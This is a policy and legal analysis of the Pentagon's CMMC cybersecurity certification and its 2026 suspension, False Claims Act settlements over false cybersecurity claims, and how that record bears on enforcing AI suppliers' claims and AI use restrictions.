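The Pentagon took about five years to put CMMC into contracts. It launched the program in 2020, then simplified it in 2021 after small businesses complained about its complexity and cost. According to the rule history in the Federal Register (2025), it proposed a rule for the revised program in December 2023 and completed it in October 2024. A second rule, in September 2025, put the requirements into contracts. Phase I began that November and required only self-assessments. Phase II, which brings in the private assessors, was to begin on November 10, 2026. *What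 the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, gives November 2027 for Level 3 assessments and November 2028 for full coverage.

GAO's March 2026 review found a serious weakness in this schedule. The Pentagon had not documented what it would do if assessors could not keep up with demand. By December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, and there were 633 certified assessors nationwide. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, although many never handle CUI. If a quarter of them needed an outside assessment every three years, the 92 firms would have to complete nearly 17,000 a year, or about 180 each, though the phases would have spread out the demand at first.

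Officials told GAO they had not analyzed such risks because the private sector was outside their control. They also said they did not know they were supposed to do so. They planned to rely on waivers if problems arose. GAO replied that waivers would not increase the number of assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine a program meant to verify compliance.

The Pentagon's staff were barely prepared either. Program officials hoped that about 113,000 people, 70 percent of the procurement workforce they were targeting, would take an introductory CMMC course within a year of the launch, but 267 had finished it by September 2025.

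### The suspension of Phase II

The Pentagon suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026. The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and cited Small Business Administration reports that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations by November, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

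*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel et al., 2026) describes two memoranda from that day. One set up a task force to review the program, and the other told contracting officers how to carry out the suspension. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), the officers had to remove outside-assessment requirements from existing contracts as well as new ones. The order also covered Level 3 assessments, which are done by the Pentagon's own team, DIBCAC. The shortage of private assessors therefore explains this part less well, although a company needed a Level 2 certificate from a private firm before it could apply for Level 3.

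Contractors must still protect the information under DFARS 252.204-7012 and complete the self-assessments from Phase I. *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026) explains that officials must still put the self-assessment requirements into contracts likely to involve the protected information. The Pentagon also kept "select government-led assessments", but its announcement did not specify how many it would carry out or how it would choose the contractors. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) adds that the Pentagon would use a list of ten basic security standards as a practical benchmark in the meantime.

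The shortage of assessors, which GAO had warned about four months earlier, was a good reason to delay, because a company that could not book an assessment would have lost contracts through no fault of its own. But the shortage justified only a slower schedule, and Davies made a broader objection. In the memorandum, quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026), she called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the Pentagon's need to expand its supplier base quickly.

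The cost argument depends on which costs CMMC added. In 2021, the Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Spread over three years, the highest figure is about $39,000 a year, which would hurt a small machine shop but not a large manufacturer. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) relayed an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

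CSIS divides small contractors' costs into the assessment, preparing evidence for it, and fixing problems. Only the first two come mainly from outside assessment. A contractor that handled CUI should already have fixed its problems under the older clause, or at least listed them honestly in its plan. If fixing them is the largest cost, many contractors had been out of compliance for years, and an assessor would only have forced them to pay for the fixes. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* similarly judged that difficulty meeting the existing standards was probably part of the reason for the halt.

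Companies new to defense work are a partial exception because they had never promised to meet the requirements, so all three costs would be new to them. The Pentagon particularly wanted to attract these companies, and they might choose other customers instead. However, they have to pay to meet the requirements even without an outside assessor, because the underlying clause still applies.

### What the 60-day review led to

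The task force included officials from the Pentagon's procurement, intelligence and legal offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The report was due in mid-September. The Pentagon also invited comments from industry until August 14 and asked which security requirements meaningfully reduced risk.

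On September 9 Davies said that the Pentagon was working through more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) relayed that more than half of the respondents supported the pause. That is weak evidence about the merits of outside assessment, because contractors had an interest in avoiding the expense, and those who had already paid for an assessment had the opposite interest.

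Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a company that sells CMMC services, summarizes an October Federal News Network investigation that complicated the official explanation. The investigation drew on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Some respondents complained about the price of outside assessments, but they also frequently mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Most of these costs come from meeting the requirements, and the uncertainty resembles a problem identified in 2019, that Pentagon offices had failed to mark CUI.

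Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. According to Hive Systems, the options included clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, and credit for work companies had already done under other security frameworks. The task force also discussed allowing more time to fix certain gaps, moving to the newer edition of NIST SP 800-171, and restarting Phase II with a narrower scope. As of October 30 these were only proposals, and the Pentagon had not announced a new date for outside assessments.

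### How much to trust a self-assessment

Self-assessment has more merit than the audit findings alone suggest. It costs far less than an outside assessment, and a contractor knows its own network better than an outside assessor does. Working through the 110 requirements can also reveal problems the contractor had overlooked. An outside assessment describes the network only at the time of the visit, and the network keeps changing. Davies made a similar point when she asked for a more dynamic program that relies less on assessments at a single moment.

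Private assessors also have interests of their own. Contractors choose and pay them, and an assessor known for failing its clients may lose business. The Cyber AB checks for bad practice, but it also favors the program. It told the task force that CMMC's market-based approach was "the converse of bureaucracy", although contractors may wait months for an expensive assessment.

Most of these points, though, support better outside checking rather than a return to trust. If a certificate goes out of date too quickly, the Pentagon could check smaller things more often. GAO describes free National Security Agency services that scan the internet-facing parts of a contractor's network or simulate an attack. They test only some of the requirements, but they don't depend on the contractor's self-assessment. About 1,600 participants used the agency's services in August 2025, less than 1 percent of the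 number of companies that supply the Pentagon.

Another cheap option would be for DIBCAC to inspect a small random sample of contractors each year and compare its scores with theirs. This would show the Pentagon how reliable self-assessments are and give contractors more reason to be careful, since any of them could be inspected. The "select" assessments that remain in force could serve this purpose if the Pentagon chose some of the companies at random and published the results.

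Opponents of the pause argue that the threat is too serious to rely on trust. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create CMMC, opposes loosening the standard now. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) points out that adversaries target contractors because so much sensitive information sits outside government networks. It accepts a role for self-assessments but distinguishes them from independent checks.

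A low self-assessed score is probably more reliable than a high one. Contractors have little reason to invent gaps, so a posted 60 is good evidence that the company has at least the gaps it reports. A posted 110 may reflect an excellent network, but it may also result from a careless reading of the requirements, a forgotten server or a lie. The Pentagon can therefore use self-assessments to find contractors that need help, but they are much less useful for deciding which ones it can trust with a weapon's design.

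With Phase II suspended, a contractor that overstates its score has less to fear from assessors and relatively more from lawsuits. Ramish and Prince expect the pause to increase risk under the False Claims Act because contractors' own statements about compliance will face closer scrutiny. An accurate outside assessment would have caught a mistaken score before the Pentagon relied on it, but a lawsuit usually comes after the government has paid, when the information may already have leaked.

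## How the False Claims Act punishes false compliance claims

A defense contractor that overstates its cybersecurity risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against cheating the government out of money. The contractor can owe three times what the government lost, and a whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the proceeds. Some cases have involved very large overstatements. One company gave itself a perfect score before Pentagon assessors put it near the bottom of the scale. But few companies are caught each year, usually because an insider complained, and they tend to settle five to ten years after the alleged violation began. The same law applies to AI suppliers that knowingly make false statements to get government money.

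### What makes a claim false

A contractor that breaks its contract violates the Act only if it asks for government money, usually by sending an invoice, and knows the request is false. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay.

A claim for payment can be false under the Act even if the invoice is accurate on its face. Suppose a machine shop bills the Navy for 500 valves and delivers 500 good ones. Its claim may still be false if it won the contract by posting a cybersecurity score it knew was wrong, which lawyers call fraudulent inducement. The claim may also be false if the shop implied by billing that it had kept an important promise when it had not, which lawyers call implied false certification.

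"Knowing" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge, and the government does not have to prove that the contractor intended to defraud anyone. A contractor that posts a score without checking its network may therefore be liable, while a careful one that honestly misreads a requirement is not.

A contractor that loses owes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim, recently about $14,000 to $28,000. Suppose the machine shop sent the Navy 24 monthly invoices for $100,000 each, and a court decided that the work was worth 10 percent less without the promised security. The Navy's loss would be $240,000, and with the lowest penalties the shop would owe:

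3 × $240,000 + 24 × $14,000 = $720,000 + $336,000 = $1,056,000

The 10 percent is the hardest number to establish. The shop would argue that the Navy got the valves it ordered and lost nothing. The government might argue that it would never have hired the shop if it had known the truth, and ask for three times the full $2.4 million. Because the size of the loss is so open to dispute, both sides have good reason to settle.

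### The materiality test in *Escobar*

A broken requirement is material if it had a natural tendency to influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained how to apply this test in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). In that case, a teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that most of the people who treated her lacked the proper licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, using codes for specific kinds of therapy and staff.

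The Court unanimously held that such bills could be false even though they did not mention licenses. Anyone reading the codes would assume that qualified people had provided the therapy, so the omission made the bills misleading half-truths.

The justices also wanted to stop the Act from turning every breach of contract into fraud, and they called the materiality test "demanding". A requirement is not material just because the contract labels it a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay if it had known of the breach. The Court gave the example of a health contractor that bills for medical services but uses foreign staplers when its contract requires American-made ones. The contractor has broken a rule, but the rule probably has nothing to do with why the government pays.

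The government's response to a known breach matters much more. If officials consistently refuse to pay over a certain breach, the requirement is probably material. If they pay a claim in full despite actually knowing of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. If they regularly pay that type of claim with the same knowledge and have not signaled a change in position, that is also strong evidence against materiality.

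This part of the test could help many defense contractors. The Pentagon's Inspector General had reported since 2019 that contractors commonly lacked basic protections, and the Pentagon kept paying them. A contractor could argue that the Pentagon knew the whole industry fell short and did not care enough to stop paying. But the Court wrote about actual knowledge of particular violations, and a general suspicion about the industry is much weaker evidence. The argument is also harder for a contractor that reported a false score, because it kept officials from learning how badly it was doing.

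Contractors may also cite the Pentagon's July 2026 suspension of outside CMMC assessments as a sign that the requirements are unimportant. This argument seems weak because the requirements stayed in force.

### Whistleblowers and the government's control over their suits

Private citizens can sue under the Act on the government's behalf, and they bring most of its cases. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits, while the government opened 401 investigations, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Suits that whistleblowers filed that year or earlier produced more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

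The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so the company does not see it while the government investigates. The seal lasts 60 days, but a judge can extend it. The government then takes over the case or leaves the whistleblower to run it. A successful whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and those who litigate without the government receive the higher shares.

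A whistleblower can start a case that officials would rather avoid, but the government can have it dismissed. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026), the court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government at first declined to join the suit but later stepped in to end it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a heavy burden to litigate.

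Some judges doubt that the Constitution allows private citizens to sue on the government's behalf. In 2023, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" against such suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. A federal trial judge in Florida later ruled that whistleblowers who bring these suits exercise the power of federal officers without a proper appointment.

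The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on September 1, 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions, But Their Future* (2026) explains that the appeals court found whistleblowers are not officers because their role ends with the case. The court sent two other questions back to the trial judge: whether these suits take executive power away from the president, and whether they interfere with the president's duty to ensure the laws are carried out. Every federal appeals court that has ruled on the constitutional challenges has rejected them, but several Fifth Circuit judges have said they want to reconsider. The Third Circuit heard the same arguments in March in an appeal over a $1.64 billion jury award, then referred the case to mediation.

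Whistleblower suits therefore remain available. If the Supreme Court struck them down, the government could still sue contractors, but it would have to find many more of the violations itself, and it has not been good at finding them in cybersecurity.

### Aerojet Rocketdyne

Brian Markus joined the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in June 2014 as senior director of cybersecurity. He sued in 2015, alleging that he had found Aerojet was not meeting the cybersecurity requirements for Pentagon and NASA contracts. The Record reported that, according to his lawsuit, the company had promised him a budget of $10 million to $15 million, 5 to 10 employees and up to 25 contractors.

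The government left Markus to litigate the case alone. Aerojet argued that it had told the government about some of its gaps, and that the government knew the defense industry was struggling to comply. In 2019 the trial judge refused to dismiss the suit. He reasoned that even if the government never expected full compliance, it could still have cared how far short the company fell. That seems right, because an official can accept a few disclosed gaps without agreeing to accept any number of others that a company hides.

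The two sides settled on the second day of trial in 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act*, so a jury never decided whether the gaps were material. Markus received $2.61 million of the $9 million settlement, or 29 percent, which is close to the maximum share. He had spent about seven years on the case, and a whistleblower with less money or patience might have given up.

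The Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021, six years after Markus sued, to pursue companies that knowingly sell deficient cybersecurity products, misrepresent their security practices or fail to report breaches.

### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, posted a score of 104 in January 2021, which meant that its gaps added up to only 6 points. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142, which meant that its gaps added up to 252 points. MORSECORP did not correct the score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

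The low score reflected serious failures. From 2018 to September 2022, another company hosted MORSECORP's email without meeting the required security standard. Until January 2021, MORSECORP lacked a complete written security plan for each of its systems. Some of its missing controls could have let an attacker break into the network or steal defense information.

MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit over its cybersecurity, and the whistleblower received $851,000. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* reports that the company admitted the facts behind the settlement and accepted responsibility for them.

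The consultant's warning matters most for proving knowledge. In January 2021 MORSECORP might have misunderstood the scoring method, though an error of 246 points would suggest carelessness. In July 2022 the consultant told the company that its score was wrong, and the company left the higher score in place.

### LOGZONE

LOGZONE, an Alabama company, provided logistics, inventory and facilities support under two Navy contracts at Stennis Space Center. It posted a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny of*. When the Pentagon's DIBCAC assessed the company in February 2024, it gave a score of −170.

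DIBCAC's assessment seems to have started this case, because the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* does not mention a whistleblower. DIBCAC did not check the self-assessment for 28 months, and the case settled another 28 months later, in June 2026.

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, including $253,572 in restitution. If the restitution equals the government's estimate of its loss, LOGZONE paid double damages. A court could have ordered triple damages plus a penalty for every invoice, which on that estimate would have cost the company at least $253,572 more than settling.

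The law firm Baker Donelson's *Cybersecurity Compliance Remains a False Claims Act Risk Despite CMMC Phase II* argues that the Justice Department will treat a 280-point gap as a knowing misrepresentation. A gap that large makes an honest mistake hard to believe, but without the settlement, the government would still have had to show what LOGZONE's managers knew or recklessly ignored.

The dates also raise a problem under *Escobar*. The government alleged that LOGZONE's false claims continued until March 2025, 13 months after DIBCAC's assessment. If Navy officials knew about the −170 score and kept paying in full, LOGZONE could have argued that the requirements were not material. The officials might have answered that the company was fixing its network and the Navy needed the services in the meantime, and some courts have accepted similar explanations. LOGZONE's argument would have been much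 weaker for invoices from before February 2024, when the Navy had only the perfect score.

### Other cybersecurity settlements

Insiders also began most of the other cases. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, reports that the former cybersecurity director of ILC, an aerospace company, received $2.35 million from the company's settlement. A former director of engineering sued Raytheon, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The whistleblower in the Honeywell case is a former employee, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). The last column of the table shows the time from the start of the alleged breach to the settlement.

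| Company or university | Amount | Alleged breach | How the case arose | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Stored sensitive data in an unsafe cloud; missing security plans | Former cybersecurity director sued | 8 |
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Sold gene-sequencing machines with known software vulnerabilities | Former executive sued | About 9 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Missing controls on a system used for 29 contracts and subcontracts | Former engineering director sued | 10 |
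| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | Missing controls on one network | Former employee sued | 6 |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital | $1.75 million | Missing controls under an Air Force contract | Self-disclosure | 7 |
| Penn State | $1.25 million | Missing controls on 15 contracts; did not fix known gaps | Whistleblower sued | 6 |
| Georgia Tech | $875,000 | Missing controls in research for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Former cybersecurity staff sued | 6 |

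Some companies paid for alleged failures that began before they bought the business. Nightwing bought part of Raytheon's business in 2024, three years after the alleged failures ended. Ingersoll Rand acquired ILC Dover in June 2024 and said that by October it had fixed problems ILC had allegedly neglected for six years. Buyers that can inherit this liability have good reason to examine a contractor's cybersecurity before a purchase, and those checks cost the Pentagon nothing.

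Contractors may also disclose violations themselves, rather than leaving insiders or assessors to expose them. The Justice Department gave Aero Turbine and its private equity owner credit for cooperating, which Baker Donelson reports included disclosing the problem themselves. A contractor that expects a former employee to sue may prefer to report first and pay less.

Companies generally settle these cases without admitting liability. ILC's parent and LOGZONE both did so, and the Justice Department describes the claims it settles as allegations. MORSECORP is a partial exception because it accepted responsibility for specific facts. The settlements are weaker evidence than verdicts, since a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial or the risk of triple damages. They also give judges few opportunities to decide when a cybersecurity requirement is material.

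### How much the settlements deter

Baker Donelson counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, worth more than $52 million, citing the Justice Department's January 2026 statistics release. The department's announcement confirms the overall total of $6.8 billion but gives no cybersecurity total. Baker Donelson names seven of the settlements, which were with Raytheon, MORSECORP, Illumina, Aero Turbine, Penn State, Georgia Tech and Health Net, which ran a military health insurance contract and settled for $11.25 million. These seven add up to about $37.9 million, so the other two would have to total at least $14 million, which is plausible because several of the named settlements were around $10 million.

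Cybersecurity therefore made up less than 1 percent of the money recovered under the Act that year, while health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion. Cybersecurity was also a small part of recoveries in Pentagon-related cases, which the law firm Covington (2026) puts at more than $600 million. But Baker Donelson reports that cybersecurity recoveries more than tripled in each of the past two years, which means they were below $6 million in fiscal 2023.

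These numbers are tiny next to the number of contractors. If a quarter of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers come under DFARS 252.204-7012, nine settlements a year amount to one for every 5,600 contractors. This overstates the risk slightly, because at least Illumina's case was about a product rather than a defense contractor's network. Spread over all 50,000 contractors, the payments come to:

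$52 million ÷ 50,000 = $1,040 per contractor per year

An outside assessment could have cost as much as $39,000 a year. A contractor that looked only at the average penalty might decide that exaggerating its score was worth the risk.

But the average is a poor guide to the risk for a contractor that lies. The Act does not punish an honest low score, so the payments should be divided only among contractors that knowingly overstated their compliance. Nobody knows how many did, but if it was one in ten, the average would rise to $10,400 a year. Legal fees, lost contracts and the chance of triple damages would raise the cost further. The risk is also much greater for a contractor whose security director has just quit in anger than for one whose managers have told nobody about the false claim.

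The ratio cannot show how many contractors the law has deterred either. A company that fixes its network for fear of a lawsuit never appears in the settlement figures, so a low number of cases could mean that the law works well or that few violations are detected. The figures also lag by years. Whistleblower suits filed today may remain under seal for a long time, and Raytheon's 2025 settlement concerned conduct that began in 2015.

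Given the Pentagon's audits, weak detection is the more likely explanation for at least part of the period. The Inspector General's 2019 findings came before the government had settled any of the cases described here. It is unclear whether contractors have become more honest since then.

### False statements in AI sales

The Act applies to an AI supplier as it does to any other company that takes government money. It also applies under an other transaction agreement, because it covers requests for payment whether or not the ordinary procurement rules apply. A supplier could be liable for lying about what its model can do, how its safeguards work or whether it has complied with a clause in its contract.

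Illumina's case is the closest precedent because the alleged problem was in the product it sold. The whistleblower sued in September 2023. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the government alleged that Illumina lacked systems for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in its software. GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses with $11.5 Million in False Claims* adds that the government accused the company of falsely certifying compliance with recognized security standards over seven years of sales. Illumina settled without admitting liability.

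An AI supplier could be in a similar position. Suppose a company sells an agency a document-summarizing tool and states in its bid that it tests every release against prompt injection, an attack in which hidden instructions in a document take control of the model. If the company stopped testing after the first release to save money, each later invoice could be a false claim. The agency would not have to show that an attack had succeeded, but if none had, the two sides would argue about how much the agency had lost.

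Knowledge would often be harder to prove for claims about a model than for claims about a network. A contractor either uses multifactor authentication or doesn't, but a model's behavior varies with the prompt and can change with an update. If a supplier reports a 2 percent error rate from an honest test and the agency sees 10 percent in practice, the supplier was probably just wrong. The case is much stronger if the supplier ran several tests and reported only the best one, or made up the number.

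Vague contract duties make proof even harder. GSA's new AI clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions, and a supplier can defend many choices as reasonable. The clause also requires suppliers to report material violations within 72 hours, which is easier to enforce. If a supplier's records show that managers learned of a violation in March but didn't tell the agency until June, the main dispute would be whether the delay mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

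Materiality depends on what the agency wanted to buy. Suppose a developer tells the Pentagon that its classifiers block mass surveillance, but the classifiers do not work. The statement is false, but Pentagon officials who had asked for a model without such limits might well have paid anyway. Suppose instead that the developer accepts an "any lawful use" clause and secretly trains the model to refuse some lawful requests. The government could cite Hegseth's January memo to show that the refusals mattered to it. In Pentagon sales, the Act may therefore be more dangerous for a developer that hides a safeguard than for one that exaggerates it.

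A developer could avoid this risk by telling the Pentagon what the model refuses. If officials test the model, see the refusals and keep paying, *Escobar* gives the developer a strong defense. Civilian agencies may value safeguards more than the Pentagon does. If a health agency bought a model partly because the seller promised to block instructions for making biological weapons, the agency could reasonably call that promise material.

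A developer can face a suit even if it has no contract with the government. Swiss Automation, which machines metal parts for Pentagon prime contractors, agreed to pay $421,234 over its failure to protect drawings. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234 to Resolve Alleged False* describes the allegation that the company "caused the submission of false claims" by others. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that gives a prime contractor false test results could be liable if the contractor relies on them when billing the Pentagon. A prime contractor that did not know the results were false would have a good defense.

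Insiders would probably expose many such cases, as they did in cybersecurity. An engineer who ran a safety test knows whether the company reported it accurately, while an agency may see only the final number. The engineer would have a harder time suing if the evidence were classified, because even filing a lawsuit under seal does not entitle a whistleblower to share secrets with a lawyer who lacks clearance. The government could also ask a judge to dismiss the case if officials depended on the model and did not want a public dispute about it.

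## How far the cybersecurity record applies to AI use restrictions

The cybersecurity record suggests that AI use restrictions will be hard to enforce. The Pentagon had inspectors, a scoring system and a law with triple damages behind its cybersecurity clauses, and the government still catches only a few contractors a year. But the comparison is seriously limited because the government enforces cybersecurity clauses against suppliers, whereas a supplier has to enforce a use restriction against the government. For most deployments, this makes enforcement even harder than the cybersecurity record suggests. Enforcement is easier when the developer runs the model itself, because it can block a forbidden request before any harm occurs.

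### Why the False Claims Act gives a developer no claim

The False Claims Act requires a false claim for payment. An agency that uses a model for forbidden surveillance has not made one, because it is paying for the model. A whistleblower also sues under the Act on behalf of the United States, so a suit against the agency would amount to the United States suing itself. The developer is left with the slow remedies of contract law, however serious the agency's breach.

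In principle, a developer could sue a prime contractor under the Act as a whistleblower on the government's behalf. Suppose a contractor promises a developer that military users will not profile Americans with the developer's model, then builds a profiling tool on the model and bills the Pentagon for it. The developer would probably lose. The contractor may never have mentioned its promise to the Pentagon, in which case its invoices did not mislead the government. Even if it had repeated the promise to the Pentagon, the breach would have to be material under *Escobar*, and officials who wanted a profiling tool would be unlikely to have refused payment over the breach. The government could also ask a judge to dismiss the case.

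The developer would have a better case if the contractor had falsely told the Pentagon that it held the rights to every lawful use of the tool. Officials might care about the false claim because the developer could cut off the contractor and leave troops without the tool. A civilian agency might also care about a broken restriction if it had asked for that restriction, perhaps to reassure the public. In both cases the government would be the victim and would receive any money recovered, apart from the whistleblower's share.

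### The two regimes compared

| | Defense cybersecurity clauses | AI use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Contractors | The agency and anyone using the model on its behalf |
| Who can inspect | Pentagon assessors, under a contract clause | The developer, if it runs the model or has negotiated access |
| Standard | 110 requirements and a numerical score | Disputed words such as "mass" and "intentionally" |
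| Who gains by reporting | A whistleblower, who can keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered | Almost nobody |
| Penalty | Triple damages plus a sum for each false claim | Usually small damages, or the loss of the model |
| What secrecy hides | Some details of the breach, from the public | The use itself, often from the developer too |

The lack of a measurable standard matters even when the developer has all the facts. When Pentagon assessors gave LOGZONE a score of −170, the company could not easily defend the 110 it had given itself. But two honest reviewers could examine the same search for visitors to one mosque and disagree about whether it was mass surveillance.

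Secrecy also affects enforcement of the two kinds of clause differently. The government enforces cybersecurity clauses and already has access to the secrets involved, whereas an agency accused of breaching a use restriction largely controls who may see the evidence.

Congress's recent AI rules for the Pentagon mostly resemble the cybersecurity clauses. LawAI notes that the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and guidelines for buying new ones. The same act ordered a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner op-ed *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Officials can meet all of these requirements without checking whether a military user has broken a developer's restrictions.

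In some respects, though, a use restriction should be easier to enforce than a cybersecurity clause. Contractors often break cybersecurity clauses through neglect, because compliance takes money and work. An agency can comply with a ban on surveillance by not running forbidden searches, so violations may be rarer. Those that do occur are more likely to be deliberate, and the officials responsible may have a legal justification ready.

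A developer also has far fewer customers to watch. The Pentagon had to oversee a huge number of contractors, and its contracting offices had no process for checking their compliance. A developer may have only one or two military agreements, and its employees may care a great deal about its red lines.

The comparison favors AI restrictions most when the developer runs the system. A private cybersecurity assessor would have visited a contractor every three years, while a classifier can check every request and stop some immediately. Tillipman argued in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* that OpenAI's control of its cloud and safeguards might restrict the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. That is plausible for requests that a classifier can recognize, but much less so for misuse that depends on an analyst's purpose or a program's scale.

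### An estimate for each deployment arrangement

A developer has to get through five steps to enforce a restriction. The percentages below are illustrative guesses at its chance of getting through each step if it has got through the earlier ones, for a forbidden use that officials keep quiet about. Multiplying them gives the chance of getting through all five.

| Step | Developer's own cloud | Copy on a classified network | Prime contractor's product |
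|---|---|---|---|
| Every relevant contract includes the restriction | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| The wording clearly covers the use | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The developer learns of the use | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| The developer has a remedy that works in time | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| The developer is willing to use it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 4.9% | 0.09% | 0.2% |

For the developer's own cloud, the calculation is:

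0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.049

Four of these five chances are even or better, yet the developer gets through all the steps only about once in 20 times.

A reasonable estimate for a model in the developer's own cloud is between 2 and 20 percent. The range is wide mainly because OpenAI has not published who can read prompts or how much discretion it really has over its safety stack. The chance is higher for requests that a classifier blocks automatically, because nobody at the company has to decide whether to confront the Pentagon.

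The chance is probably well below 1 percent for a copy on a classified network. The developer would have to rely on an insider or a journalist to learn of the use, and then on a court or public pressure to stop it. The chance is usually about as low for a prime contractor's product, because the contractor may not have passed the restriction on and has little reason to report its customer. If the product sends its requests to the developer's cloud, the chance may approach the estimate for cloud use.

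Multiplying averages can mislead, because the steps are related. A flagrant violation, such as profiling every American in a dataset, is easier to recognize, more clearly forbidden and more embarrassing for the Pentagon to defend. With a developer-run model, the chances might then be:

0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.30

So the developer might stop nearly a third of flagrant violations while stopping very few of the ambiguous ones.

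An agency that repeats a forbidden use also gives the developer more opportunities to notice. But repetition does little for the other steps, since it doesn't change whether the contract covers the use. Better monitoring would achieve little without a better remedy. Even if the developer were certain to find out, its chance of enforcing the restriction in the first example would rise from 4.9 percent to only about 12 percent. For the copy on a classified network, raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 percent would still leave the chance of enforcement below 1 percent.

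These estimates cover only enforcement. Many officials will comply with a restriction because their agency agreed to it, even if they know the developer could never catch them breaking it.

### Logs, reviewers and whistleblowers

Keeping logs would make breaches easier to detect. Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. A contract could require the Pentagon to keep the prompts and scores for a fixed period and let an auditor both sides accept examine them.

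The auditor's workload would depend on how common the violations were. Suppose one request in 1,000 breaks a restriction. A random sample of 3,000 requests would then have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation:

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

At two minutes each, reading the sample would take 100 hours. If only one request in 100,000 broke the restriction, the auditor would need to read about 300,000 requests over 10,000 hours for the same chance. Random audits could therefore find a routine practice with modest effort, but they would probably miss an isolated incident. The auditor could improve the odds by starting with the prompts that the monitor scored as risky.

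The Pentagon has a good reason to resist, because a foreign spy who obtained a record of everything its analysts ask would learn what the military knows and is planning. It would be safer to keep the logs on the government's network and give the developer only the auditor's conclusion.

The Pentagon might accept such an audit in exchange for the right to audit the developer. Tillipman considers the government's failure to secure enough transparency and audit rights from AI companies a bigger problem than the dispute over use restrictions. The developer could therefore open its testing records to a cleared auditor if the Pentagon did the same with its usage logs.

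The Pentagon's Inspector General could do this work without a new contract term, since the office already audits classified programs. But the office is part of the Pentagon and depends on Pentagon leaders to act on its findings. About half the recommendations in its 2019 cybersecurity audit were unresolved when the audit was published. The president can also remove the Inspector General, as Trump did in January 2025.

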